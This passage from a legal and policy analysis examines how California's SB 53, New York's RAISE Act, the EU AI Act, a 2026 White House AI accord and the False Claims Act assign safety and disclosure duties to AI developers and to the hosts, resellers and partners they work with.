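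The state laws consider affiliates mainly when counting a developer's revenue. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another. The law adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own when deciding whether the developer is "large" and has extra duties. Revenue from a venture could therefore push the developer that controls it over the $500 million threshold, even if the venture itself owes no safety duty. A venture split equally between two owners might not count as an affiliate.

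A false statement about partners can be punished only if the developer makes it. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers can face a penalty for materially false statements about their compliance, according to the National Law Review.

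The result would depend on who knew about the night shift:

- If the developer knew and still published that every host used the two-person rule, California's Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for the violation.
- If the host had lied to the developer, the developer would probably escape, because the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The host would escape the state penalty too, though the developer could sue it.
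- If the developer knew but had published nothing about its hosts, it would have made no false statement about them.

California's AI law gives a developer some reason to check with its hosts, because a developer that never asked them would have more trouble showing that its statement was reasonable. But only the Attorney General can sue under the law, according to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*, and the law doesn't apply where it conflicts with a federal contract. A federal buyer could therefore override part of it by agreeing to conflicting terms.

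New York will have a regulator that could look further. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that the RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. From 1 January 2027, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model changes. The office should therefore learn if a developer sells a model to a joint venture, but licensing the model to the venture or signing a new hosting contract wouldn't obviously require a new statement.

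The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lists a section on rulemaking. The office might use that authority to make developers name their hosts and describe how they check them, but it couldn't easily treat the hosts themselves as developers. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the final amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $3 million even for a repeat violation. Illinois has the same limits.

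### What European law adds

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 25 will require a system's suppliers, as well as its provider, to have a written agreement. But the agreement is meant to help the provider understand what it has bought, and it doesn't oblige a host to protect a developer's weights.

The second is Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. It requires the model's provider to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, but places no duty on the host. The European Commission can fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A developer that gave the Commission a false answer about how its hosts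 control access to machines could therefore face a far larger fine than it would under California law.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice shows signatories how to meet these duties. It addresses insider threats with measures such as background checks on contractors who could access the weights, and it expects developers to make it easy for downstream companies to report serious incidents to them. A developer must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* notes that in California, theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury.

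The code binds only the companies that sign it, and they sign as model providers. A developer would have to write the contractor checks into its own contracts, and the five-day period wouldn't start until the developer heard about the theft. The Act does let companies that build on a model complain to the AI Office about its provider, but that doesn't help a developer whose partner is careless.

### The White House Accord

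The US government's newest safety agreement with AI companies doesn't mention partners either. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The Accord is fewer than 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

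*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

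The signatories of the superintelligence accord declared that every company is responsible for "its own technology". The long extracts in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) place no duty on hosts, contractors or affiliates, and do not require signatories to pass the commitments on to them. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon, which both host Claude, had executives at the White House lunch but did not sign.

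An outside auditor could ask about the hosts that rent machines to a signatory, because the controls are supposed to work during training and deployment, and both often happen on rented machines. A signatory could include its hosts in the auditor's instructions now, because the six companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditor would also need a host's permission to inspect the host's building.

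Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that falsely claimed to have checked its hosts would break no rule in the Accord, though it might break SB 53 or general laws against misleading customers and investors. Duball points out that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims, off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors.

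The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense. If Congress did so, it could extend them to hosts, as it extended health-privacy duties to the contractors that handle patients' records.

### When a broken safety term could be fraud

If a host defrauds a federal agency, the claim under the False Claims Act belongs to the government, so the developer can't waive it, even if it forgives the host. The Act also lets the host's own employees sue on the government's behalf. Several conditions would have to be met before the Act could apply to an AI safety term.

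First, a government contract would have to contain the term, directly or through a flow-down clause. The General Services Administration's new clause has one term that might qualify, the contractor's duty to report weakened safety guardrails. It doesn't cover the security of a commercial model's weights, so the host's night shift probably couldn't lead to a case under it.

This kind of case also requires that someone asked the government for money. Suppose a reseller supplies an agency with a chatbot, then switches off one of its safety filters to make it faster and doesn't tell the agency. Each monthly invoice the reseller sends afterwards is a claim for payment. The government could argue that each claim was false because the reseller was hiding that it had broken a term of the contract.

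The reseller must have acted knowingly, which under the Act includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An honest mistake about whether the filter was working wouldn't be enough, but a reseller that had good reason to suspect a problem and chose not to look could be liable. This is an important advantage over a private clause, under which a developer can usually decline to audit without penalty.

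The broken term must also have mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that this test is demanding, and that if the government kept paying when it actually knew about the violation, that is strong evidence that the term did not matter. An agency that tested the chatbot, found the filter missing and paid the next invoice anyway would damage its own case.

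A partner could be liable under the Act even if it never billed the agency. If the cloud company had switched off the filter and assured the reseller that it was on, the government could argue that the cloud company caused the reseller's false invoices. The government made a similar argument against Swiss Automation, but that case settled, so no court ruled on it. The cloud company's defence would be stronger if nobody had passed the safety term down to it, because it could more plausibly deny knowing that the filter mattered to the government.

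These sums might not deter a large company. The Act allows damages of three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the agency paid $200,000 a year for the chatbot and the court treated all of it as lost, the damages for one year would be $600,000. A company that supplied chatbots to the whole government would owe much more, but misuse by private customers wouldn't increase the amount, however much harm it caused.

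An agency could improve its chances of enforcing a safety clause against a partner by writing the safety term as a specific task, requiring it to flow down to every firm that can change the safeguards, and stating that compliance is material to payment. Clause 52.222-90 already includes such a statement for diversity programmes. The statement wouldn't settle the question of materiality in court, but a partner would find it much harder to argue that the government didn't care about compliance.
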